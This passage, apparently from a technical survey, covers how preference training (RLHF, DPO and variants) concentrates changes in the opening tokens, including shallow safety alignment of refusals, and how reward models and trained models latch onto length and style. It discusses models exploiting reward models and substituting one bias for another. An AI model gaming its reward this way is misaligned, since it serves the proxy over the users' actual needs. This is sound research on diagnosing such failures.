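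A small change in rank can still be important, though. In the pens problem, "four" might be the base model's second choice after "12". Lin and colleagues would count a switch to "four" as marginal, but it would make the answer correct.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found a similar concentration in safety training and named it shallow safety alignment. Chat models differed most from their base models in the first few tokens, where a refusal usually begins. Starting a base model's response with a refusal phrase was enough to make most of its responses safe. For Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The paper points out that reinforcement learning scores responses the model itself writes. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the scores provide little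 incentive to change later tokens.

Refusals are unusual because the first few words largely determine what kind of response follows. When a response opens with a greeting and then gives the price of twelve pens, the greeting doesn't determine the price.

### Training on part of each response

KL divergence shows where a model has changed, which may not be where the data contain information about the preference. To locate that information, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut both responses in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and trained a reward model on what was left. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of pairs whose better response is known. Three of the four training sets contain mainly model-written responses. The fourth, SHP, contains responses written by people, so training on it tests whether the effect comes from the way language models generate text.

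| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

In all four datasets, the first half of each response was about as useful as the whole response, or more useful. The first quarter was clearly worse, but still far better than chance in most datasets. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% and 70.5% with the first 10%.

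Some large changes in opposite directions don't show in the totals. Training on only the first 40% of each Skywork response, rather than all of it, lowered the reward model's score on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised its score on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. Training on the first half of each RLHFlow response raised the reasoning score from 59.8% to 83.7%. The model trained on full responses had probably learned something from the later text that misled it on these tests, since it seems unlikely that the first half contains so much more information about reasoning than the whole response does. With UltraFeedback, the reasoning score fell instead, from 70.6% to 66.8% with the first 40% and to 56.5% with the first quarter.

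Cutting both responses in the pens pair to 40% of their length leaves "Happy to help! You want the price of twelve pens when three" and "12 times". The correct method and both prices are lost. A reward model could still learn to score greetings and restatements higher, or an immediate multiplication lower. It could also learn to score longer responses higher, because cutting each response to the same fraction keeps the longer one longer. Good results from truncated pairs could therefore come from several easily learned signals, only some of which are specific to the opening.

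The DPO version of the experiment is weaker evidence that the first few words are enough. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on full responses. Training on only the first half of each response gave 25.2%, and the first 40% gave 24.9%, but the first quarter gave 21.1%, which is no improvement. Whatever helped the model was mostly missing from the first quarter, even though it contains the opening tokens, where divergence is highest. Full training gained only 3.4 points, so small differences between the runs don't mean much.

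### Young's theorem

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains mathematically why training changes the start of a response most. Its theorem is about reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete responses and each one gets a single reward. Young minimises a harm score between 0 and 1, but the same argument works for maximising correctness, where the reward R(y) is 1 if the response y is correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

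Now stop the model after t tokens and let it finish the response many times. The average reward of these completions is

hₜ = E[ R(y) | y₁ … yₜ ]

Before the first token, h₀ is the model's average reward on this prompt. After the last token, hₜ equals the actual reward. Each token changes the expected reward by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, so

R(y) = h₀ + Σₜ Δₜ

Δₜ averages to zero over the tokens the model might write next, because hₜ₋₁ is already the average of hₜ over those tokens. A sequence whose changes average to zero in this way is called a martingale.

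The next ingredient is a standard identity for the gradient of an expected reward:

∇E[R] = E[ R(y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The gradient of a token's log-probability, known in statistics as the score function, is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. Replacing R(y) with h₀ plus the changes gives a product for every pair of a change Δₛ and a token yₜ. When s comes before t, Δₛ is already fixed, and the score function averages to zero over the possible next tokens. When s comes after t, Δₛ itself averages to zero. Only the products with s = t remain, so

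∇E[R] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance is taken over the choice of the next token, and it is large when that choice strongly affects the expected reward. If the first k tokens determine the reward, hₜ is the same whatever the model writes after them. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so positions after k contribute nothing to the reward gradient. Young calls k the harm horizon.

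For a choice between two options, the gradient on the first option's softmax score simplifies to p(1 − p)(h₁ − h₂), where p is the probability that the model picks the first option and h₁ and h₂ are the expected rewards after the first and second. Suppose that a model greets the user half the time and uses the correct method for the pens 70% of the time, with or without a greeting. It then gets the right price in 98% of cases after the correct method and 2% after the wrong one.

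| Choice | Chance of the first option | Expected correctness with each option | Push on the first option | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy" or no greeting | 50% | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0 | 0% |
| "four groups" or "12 times" | 70% | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.20 | 91% |
| "£8" or another price, after correct working | 98% | 1 and 0 | 0.02 | 9% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in correctness each choice accounts for. Young proves that these amounts add up to the total variance of the reward, and that a position that accounts for little of this variance can have only a small gradient.

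The theorem doesn't inherently favour the start of a response. Most of the push should be on the first words if the reward is for refusing, but wherever the calculation can go right or wrong if the reward is for a correct calculation. A judge can also reward things other than correctness. If a greeting added 0.1 to the reward, the push on "Happy" would be 0.025, slightly more than the push on "£8".

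The theorem assumes a fixed reward for the whole response, a single prompt, and responses sampled from the model itself. The gradient is exactly zero only if the early tokens completely determine the reward. Young also shows that the final KL divergence at each position should follow that position's share of the variance, but this requires weak training pressure and parameters that don't link one position to another. Real models use the same parameters at every position, and Young finds in an appendix that training on earlier predictions can then change later ones as a side effect, although beyond the horizon those changes are unrelated to harm. A nonzero divergence late in a response therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model anything useful there.

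### Does the theorem apply to DPO?

Young presents the analysis as covering DPO too, but the theorem doesn't describe the gradient of the DPO loss. DPO trains on fixed pairs, and its shared coefficient doesn't shrink for tokens that come after the outcome is settled, such as "£8" after correct working.

The ideal solution of the objective behind DPO does have the property Young describes. From the formula for π* in terms of the reference model, we can work out its prediction for each token:

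π*(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × Vₜ / Vₜ₋₁

Here Vₜ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the first t tokens. Once the earlier tokens determine the reward, Vₜ and Vₜ₋₁ are equal, and the ideal model continues as the reference model would. But a real DPO run uses a limited number of pairs and stops long before it reaches this solution.

The DPO loss has its own reason to change early tokens. At the first point where two responses differ, both tokens follow the same text, so their probabilities come from the same softmax. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the softmax's normalising term:

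log π("Happy" | x) − log π("12" | x) = s("Happy") − s("12")

where s is a token's score before the softmax. The push on these two scores depends only on the shared coefficient, however probable "Happy" becomes. Later tokens in the two responses follow different text, so nothing cancels, and the factor 1 − p still weakens the push on tokens that are already probable. In most pairs the responses differ within the first few tokens, so this advantage usually goes to the opening. How much of the measured divergence it explains is unclear. Low confidence is a less likely cause, since the uncertain tokens in the *ConfPO* study weren't concentrated at the start.

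### When a calculation goes right or wrong

Young's theorem makes the timing of correctness an empirical question. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes one way to study it, which is to stop the model's reasoning after each step and make it answer immediately. The series of answers shows when the model reaches its final one.

Several results suggest that the outcome of a response is often settled early. *TRACES* (2026) found that in responses that ended correctly, the model first stated the correct answer after an average of 33% of its reasoning steps. Much of what followed was checking and concluding. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. But the *TRACES* figure leaves out responses in which the model found the right answer and later abandoned it, so it doesn't show that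 the outcome was settled at that point. A third of a long solution can also be hundreds of tokens, far beyond the opening.

The result in *STEP* (2026) is compatible with early settling, even though its method worked best with more weight on later steps. The method predicts whether an answer is correct from the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers at each step. A later position includes everything before it, so it should predict the outcome at least as well. Young's gradient depends on how much each token adds, and a prediction can be most accurate at the end even if most of the improvement came at the beginning.

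Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, came closer to measuring hₜ. At each token of a GPT-3.5 response, they tried the likely alternatives and sampled new endings for each. Across seven tasks, they found many responses in which one token suddenly changed the distribution of final answers. For one question about an actor, the correct name was the most likely answer until the 34th token, when a wrong name became the most likely. Some of these turning points were at punctuation marks. A calculation can therefore still go wrong late in a response, even if the correct answer was the most likely one until then.

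### Untaught or already determined?

A small divergence late in a response may mean that preference training failed to teach the later text, leaving mistakes that the model could have learned to avoid. It may also mean that the opening determined the rest, so the reference model continues well without further change. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, favour the first explanation for safety training and argue that gradients become too weak at later positions. Young's theorem is consistent with the second. KL divergence can't distinguish between them because both predict the same curve.

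An experiment could separate them by fixing the first part of the trained model's response and having both the trained model and the reference model finish it many times. Suppose both are given the opening "Happy to help! You want the price of twelve pens when three pens cost £2." If almost every ending from either model is equally good, the opening determined the quality. If the endings vary from right to wrong and the trained model is right no more often than the reference, training didn't teach the later part. If the trained model is right much more often, a few important changes were too rare to show up in the average divergence. The experiment should also include openings written by the reference model, because the trained model might reason well only after its usual beginning.

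Qi, Qiu and colleagues did something close to the first half of this. They had the DPO model write the first t tokens of each response and the SFT model write the rest, then scored the results with a separate reward model. For a given total divergence from the SFT model, these responses scored better than responses generated by blending the two models at every token. This shows that changes near the start gain reward efficiently. But the reward model may also give higher scores for good openings, and the experiment didn't measure how much the possible endings varied in quality.

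Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that openings have a lasting effect. They had a 70-billion-parameter base model write most of a response, while a small chat model supplied a single word whenever the base model's next-word prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped towards that of a chat model. This result concerns how predictable the text became and does not show whether the answers were any better.

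The strongest evidence about reasoning comes from reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers to problems with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained this way. It measured the difference at each position with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL with a fixed maximum. On average, the divergence was highest at the start, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the models format their answers and stop. More than 83% of positions had almost no divergence in one trained version, and more than 98% in the other.

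The researchers then swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote solutions to competition problems from AIME 2024, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two differed strongly. With one trained version, changing an average of 38 tokens, less than 4% of the response, raised the base model's accuracy from about 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. With the stronger version, changing 280 tokens raised it to over 44%. In the reverse test, replacing 29 of the first trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

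The researchers also limited the number of exchanges and let the base model finish alone. The first few exchanges helped, and accuracy kept rising gradually as they allowed more. This means that the opening alone didn't determine the outcome, and that training had also taught the model something useful about the later text. In these mathematical problems, a small number of later choices matter a great deal even though the average divergence is low. At the strongly divergent positions, at least 80% of the trained model's most likely tokens were already among the base model's top three, so the ranks that Lin and colleagues counted as nearly unchanged can include these choices.

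It isn't clear whether DPO has the same effect, because preference pairs can reward the opening directly, while training on checkable answers rewards only correctness. The two interpretations may also both be right for different kinds of response, since the opening may determine how most refusals continue but much less of a calculation.

### Giving early tokens more weight

If training already changes the opening most, one could try to correct the imbalance or to exploit it. Shao and colleagues chose to exploit it. They reasoned that later tokens are usually accurate once the text before them is good, so the opening is where training can improve the response most. Their method, D²PO, multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that shrinks with position:

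m = β × ( Σₜ γᵗ aₜ⁺ − Σₜ γᵗ aₜ⁻ )

The first token is t = 0, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The best value of γ in the experiments was 0.98. At that value, the weight halves about every 34 tokens, falling to 0.13 at token 100 and 0.02 at token 200. In a long response, the first 100 tokens have about 87% of the total weight. The method would change little for the pens response because it is so short. If each word were one token, "£8" would still have 55% of the weight of "Happy".

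The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For these runs, each model wrote its own candidate responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.1% | 47.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.2% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 47.7% | 53.3% | 62.1% |

On Arena-Hard, D²PO beat DPO by 3.3 to 9.7 points. With ready-made pairs from UltraFeedback, it also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 2.2 to 5.1 points. Human evaluators also compared 200 pairs of Gemma responses to AlpacaEval prompts. They preferred D²PO in 116 cases and DPO in 48, and called the rest ties.

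Models trained with D²PO did slightly better at mathematics than models trained with DPO, even though D²PO gives so little weight to the later steps of a calculation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 scored 78.5% before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D²PO. Gemma 2 scored 87.4%, 88.5% and 88.9%. D²PO also did slightly better than DPO with both models on MATH, a harder set. Both methods lowered Llama 3's GSM8K score, and D²PO may have lowered it less because it put less pressure on the later text, where much of the working is.

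The success of gradual decay is hard to interpret because smaller weights also reduce the advantage of long responses and slow the growth of the margin, which leaves the shared coefficient larger. Shao and colleagues tested a version that kept full weight on the first part of each response and dropped the rest. It scored 54.7% with Gemma, close to ordinary DPO's 53.4% and well below the 59.7% for gradual decay. Concentrating on the start isn't enough by itself, and the later tokens seem to be useful at a low weight.

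Values of γ slightly above 1, which give later tokens more weight, did worse than DPO. But this isn't a fair test of whether later tokens matter. With γ at 1.01, token 500 has about 145 times the weight of the first token, and the total weight becomes much larger, so a few late log-ratios can dominate the margin. A better comparison would keep the total weight the same and shift it towards the reasoning, wherever that occurs in the response. fDPO is closer to this because it weights description and reasoning separately and, unlike D²PO, favours the reasoning.

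## Length and style as easy signals of quality

In the pens pair, the preferred response is about five times as long as the rejected one, so a model could learn to write longer answers without learning how to work out a price. Length is likely to be an easy signal because it differs in nearly every preference pair, whatever the subject. Headings, bold type and bulleted lists can also be easy signals, but length is simpler to measure and researchers have studied it most.

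### Three sources of length bias

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer responses more than their content justifies. Human judges, reward models and the language models that developers train can all have it.

Raters may simply like longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this in language models acting as judges, using pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. On its verbosity score, where positive values mean a preference for the longer response, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response, at −0.12. Different judges can therefore label the same responses quite differently.

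Length bias may also come from the data. Even if raters judge only the content, good answers may be longer because a full explanation takes more words. A model that can measure length more easily than quality will then use length as a substitute.

The training objective is another possible source, because DPO sums log-ratios over tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. If an update changes the log-probability of every token by the same small amount, the sum for a 300-token response changes three times as much as the sum for a 100-token response.

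| Preferred response | Change per token | Its log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | +0.05 | 15 | 5 | +1 |
| 300 tokens | −0.05 | −15 | −5 | −1 |
| 100 tokens | +0.05 | 5 | 15 | −1 |
| 100 tokens | −0.05 | −5 | −15 | +1 |

The update ignores the contents of the two responses, yet it produces a margin of 1 if its direction suits their lengths. When the longer response wins, raising every token's probability produces this margin. It also makes the model less likely to stop at each extra token, because the text continued there. When the shorter response wins, lowering every token's probability produces the margin and makes the model more likely to stop. The sum therefore only amplifies a length imbalance already in the data.

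These possible causes of length bias lead to different predictions. If the raters cause it, collecting more labels from them will reproduce it. If better answers merely happen to be longer, adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better should weaken the bias, even with the same raters. If the bias comes from summing over tokens, averaging over them should help without any change to the data, and separate reward models should be free of the bias, since they usually give one score at the last token. But reward models do show the bias, and researchers first studied it closely in them.

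### Early evidence

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. To measure how much of the reward improvement came from length, they grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close a response was to a target length.

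| Dataset | Source of labels | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | people | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | votes on a technical forum | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | prompts for good and bad answers | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the SFT model, with language models simulating human judges. Length alone doesn't explain the results on WebGPT. The model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its responses with repetition, so it had to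 reach the target length with more descriptive text.

They traced most of the bias to the reward models. On WebGPT, balancing the training pairs by length changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The model had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, so length imbalance in the training pairs can't be the whole cause.

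Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar problem in DPO. In the HH-RLHF dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. A Pythia 2.8B model trained on these dialogues with DPO wrote responses about twice as long.

Park and colleagues then used the model's implied reward to score responses. The reward had little or no correlation with length for responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for the trained model's own responses. They interpret this as a failure outside the training data, like the one that occurs when a language model exploits a reward model.

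But part of the correlation comes from how the implied reward is calculated. When the trained model writes a response, the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. A longer response adds up more of these terms, so its implied reward tends to be higher even if training had nothing to do with length. On text from other writers, the average can be negative. The result is good evidence that the sum over tokens matters on the model's own responses, but it doesn't explain why the model began to write longer ones.

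### The length penalty and SimPO

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α|y| from the reward in the objective behind DPO, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the size of the penalty. The derivation then goes through as before, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ( m + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| )

The extra term reduces how much the model learns from pairs where the preferred response is longer, even though its sign can make it look like a bonus for length. The term already accounts for part of the preference in those pairs, so there is less left to learn. With α at 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the shared coefficient starts at 54% of its usual value. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the coefficient starts at 146%.

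In the dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With a length penalty, responses hardly grew longer at first, the win rate improved throughout two epochs, and the final model beat the one trained with ordinary DPO. Park and colleagues suspect that models trained with ordinary DPO learn to write longer responses and then fail to learn more complex features.

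Length alone is probably too weak a signal to saturate the shared coefficient, though saturation is an obvious explanation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the preferred response was longer in 58% of pairs in a version of the same data. By the calculation used earlier for greetings, a signal that is right 58% of the time would reduce the average push on everything else by only about 3%. The penalty may have helped mainly by giving more weight to pairs in which a short answer won. The early peak may also be partly due to the judge, GPT-4, which tends to rate long responses higher.

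Zhao and colleagues also found that their reward models' scores rose steeply with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A fixed penalty per token can therefore be too small for short responses and too large for long ones.

SimPO deals with length by averaging log-probabilities instead. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also require the preferred response to win by at least a target margin δ:

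L = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − δ )

Without the division by length, dropping the reference model would let differences in length dominate the comparison between responses. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a response of 100 tokens totals −100 and one of 300 tokens totals −300. If the longer response is preferred, training has to raise its average to about −0.33 to match the shorter one's total. If the shorter response is preferred, its total is already higher by 200, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. DPO avoids this particular problem because both log-ratios start at zero.

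The experiments confirm that dividing by length is essential to SimPO. Removing this step lowered the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

However, Meng and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't determine how much a model writes, and DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses, its AlpacaEval responses became about 3% shorter. Summing over tokens evidently doesn't force a model to write more, and its effect depends on which responses are preferred in the training pairs.

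Averaging also changes each token's weight. If each word of the pens pair were one token, a word in "12 times 2 is 24" would have about five times the weight of a word in the preferred response. Likewise, a decisive step in a long solution has less weight than one in a short solution.

### WorldPM

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how reliance on style changes as training grows. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then trained reward models based on Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once.

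For every held-out pair, the researchers noted which answer was longer and which had more markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, then calculated how strongly each correlated with the model's choice. Voters somewhat favoured longer answers, and the models favoured them more. The correlation between the models' choices and style tended to fall with more data and larger models, but it stayed above the voters' level. Both voters' and models' choices correlated more strongly with length than with markdown.

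The researchers also divided the held-out pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the first group and 57% of the second. A rule that always chose the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model had already learned something besides length. From then on, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose by a similar amount each time the number of training pairs doubled, so each further gain took more data than the last.

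Results on other tests depended on what they measured:

- On tests with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant answers, the loss fell with more data at every model size.
- On questions with known answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any test, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently.
- On tests of human or AI taste, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

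Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were becoming less influenced by style than the judges were. They checked this by predicting each label from the model's score and four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. Adding the style features made little difference for labels from trained experts, but a large difference for votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and for labels from GPT-4. Even after this correction, more data brought no improvement on these tests, so style doesn't explain everything.

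### Is it a matter of too little training?

The *WorldPM* results suggest that models rely on style partly because they can't yet recognise quality. But those results came from training on millions of new pairs, while UltraFeedback yields about 100,000 and some expert datasets only a few thousand. Repeating a small dataset may not have the same effect as training on new pairs. In Park and colleagues' ordinary DPO run, further training kept making the responses longer without improving the win rate.

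Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that some reliance would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. They treat the margin as a weighted sum of feature differences. Reduce these to two, and let Q be the preferred response's lead in quality and N its lead in length. While margins are small, the weights that minimise the average loss solve

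E[Q²] w₁ + E[QN] w₂ = (2/β) E[Q]

E[QN] w₁ + E[N²] w₂ = (2/β) E[N]

where w₁ is the weight on quality, w₂ the weight on length, and E the average over all pairs. The table uses invented values, with E[Q²] and E[N²] equal to 1, E[QN] equal to 0.2 and E[Q] equal to 0.5. The weights are in units of 2/β.

| Average lead in length, E[N] | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
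| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.52 | −0.10 |

More data improves the estimates of the averages but doesn't change the averages themselves, so it doesn't remove the weight on length. That weight is zero only in the middle row, where preferred responses are longer by exactly the amount their higher quality predicts. This should happen if judges care only about quality and the model can measure quality perfectly, because length then adds no information about the label. In the top row, length helps predict the label even after accounting for quality, either because judges prefer longer responses or because the model's measure of quality misses something.

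This distinction helps make sense of *WorldPM*. Larger models and more data can improve the measure of quality, which reduces the need to use length as a substitute, but they can't remove the voters' own preference for length. So too little training can explain only the part of a model's reliance on length that exceeds its raters' own.

In the bottom row, preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, yet the model learns to penalise length. Balancing the averages is therefore not enough when length and quality are correlated. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), whose method cancels the average difference in style, acknowledges this limitation and relies on keeping the model close to its starting point.

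### Training on ties

To reduce the weight on irrelevant features, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in style. They choose the winner of each tie at random and otherwise train as usual. For the pens problem, a tie could consist of two responses with the same working and the same £8, only one of which has a greeting. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

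−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The average loss is 0.693 when the margin is zero and 1.127 when it is 2 or −2. The only way to lower it is to stop treating the greeting as a reason to prefer either response. Both responses have the same quality, so the tie does not directly change the weight for quality.

In one experiment, a language model had to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and the size of the lobby only correlated with quality in the training data.

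| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Correlation removed | 74% | 83% |
| Correlation reversed | 64% | 87% |

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, a tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where the margin m is the difference between the two responses' implied rewards after ordinary DPO training. If the rewards are equal, the tie has no effect. The method therefore selects the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which requires only the probabilities from the trained model and its reference model. A more elaborate selector also estimates whether each tie would move the parameters in a useful direction.

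The researchers also tried the method on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using a similar hotel task and a safety task involving emojis. In the safety task, the safe response was always preferred, but it usually had more emojis than the other response in training and fewer in the test. Training with 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 ties chosen by margin worked better than 750 random ones. The simpler selector matched the elaborate one on the hotel task and did better on the emoji task.

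Ties are easy to build in both tasks, because one can replace a hotel's lobby size or delete an emoji without affecting what matters. Shortening an explanation, however, may remove something the reader needs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse, while DPO variants that explicitly allow for ties avoided this decline. Two tied translations may differ in many points of content that happen to balance, and labeling one as better at random then adds noise about all of them.

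Tie training also depends on someone being able to recognise equal quality. A reply in the discussion of *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better* accepts that ties can't take a model beyond the best available judgment of quality. Ties can still reduce the model's reliance on features that only look good to a hasty judge.

### When correcting one bias moves the pressure to another

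*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models preferred correct solutions to GSM8K problems over incorrect ones when the correct solution was either concise or verbose. It then removed the models' length signal and tested them again.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
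| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the three models, did well only when the correct solution was verbose, and it was no better than chance without the length signal. The two newer models favoured shorter solutions on these problems, so they did worse when the correct one was verbose. Removing the length signal helped them considerably because they could also recognise correct arithmetic.

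But a better score on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee better training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that when developers remove one bias from a reward, training can exploit another feature that correlates with it. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs at each.

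| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and the model's tendency to give in to users showed no clear change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. This fits the rise in confidence well, but the fall in accuracy could have a simpler cause. A model penalized for length may leave out text that would have helped it find the answer.

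They also proved that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every response is known. They constructed cases in which all such scores are the same but training ends differently because the starting models differ. The trained model writes new responses, in which features may correlate differently. One published correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval responses. But when the researchers compared responses to the same prompt, all four modern reward models now gave shorter ones higher rewards, and for three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction.

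Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, none of which reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This can rule out substitution only among the features measured. The length penalty in DPO could also cause substitution, and Park and colleagues' win rates wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

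### When a longer answer is better

One objection to all these corrections is that style is part of quality. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged. This is reasonable for the size of a hotel lobby, but often not for the layout of an explanation. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it is complete.

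In the pens response, the restated question and the reasoning are equally long, but only the reasoning lets the user check the price and solve the next problem. A per-token penalty applies equally to both. Whether the extra length improves the response depends on what the reader would lose without it. A child learning multiplication may find the reasoning more useful than the price, and even the restatement might help, while someone at a shop counter may need only "£8".

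In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised filler in longer responses but still preferred complete responses to truncated ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that separates the general desirability of a response from the amount of information in it, and attributes the success of longer responses mainly to the added information. That would make much of the preference for length legitimate, provided the information is correct and useful.

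Length-controlled evaluations try to estimate how a model would do if its responses were as long as those of a baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ( a + φ tanh(d / s) + b g )

Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and g is the difficulty of the instruction. The regression estimates φ, the effect of length, and b, the effect of difficulty for this model. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. Setting d to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

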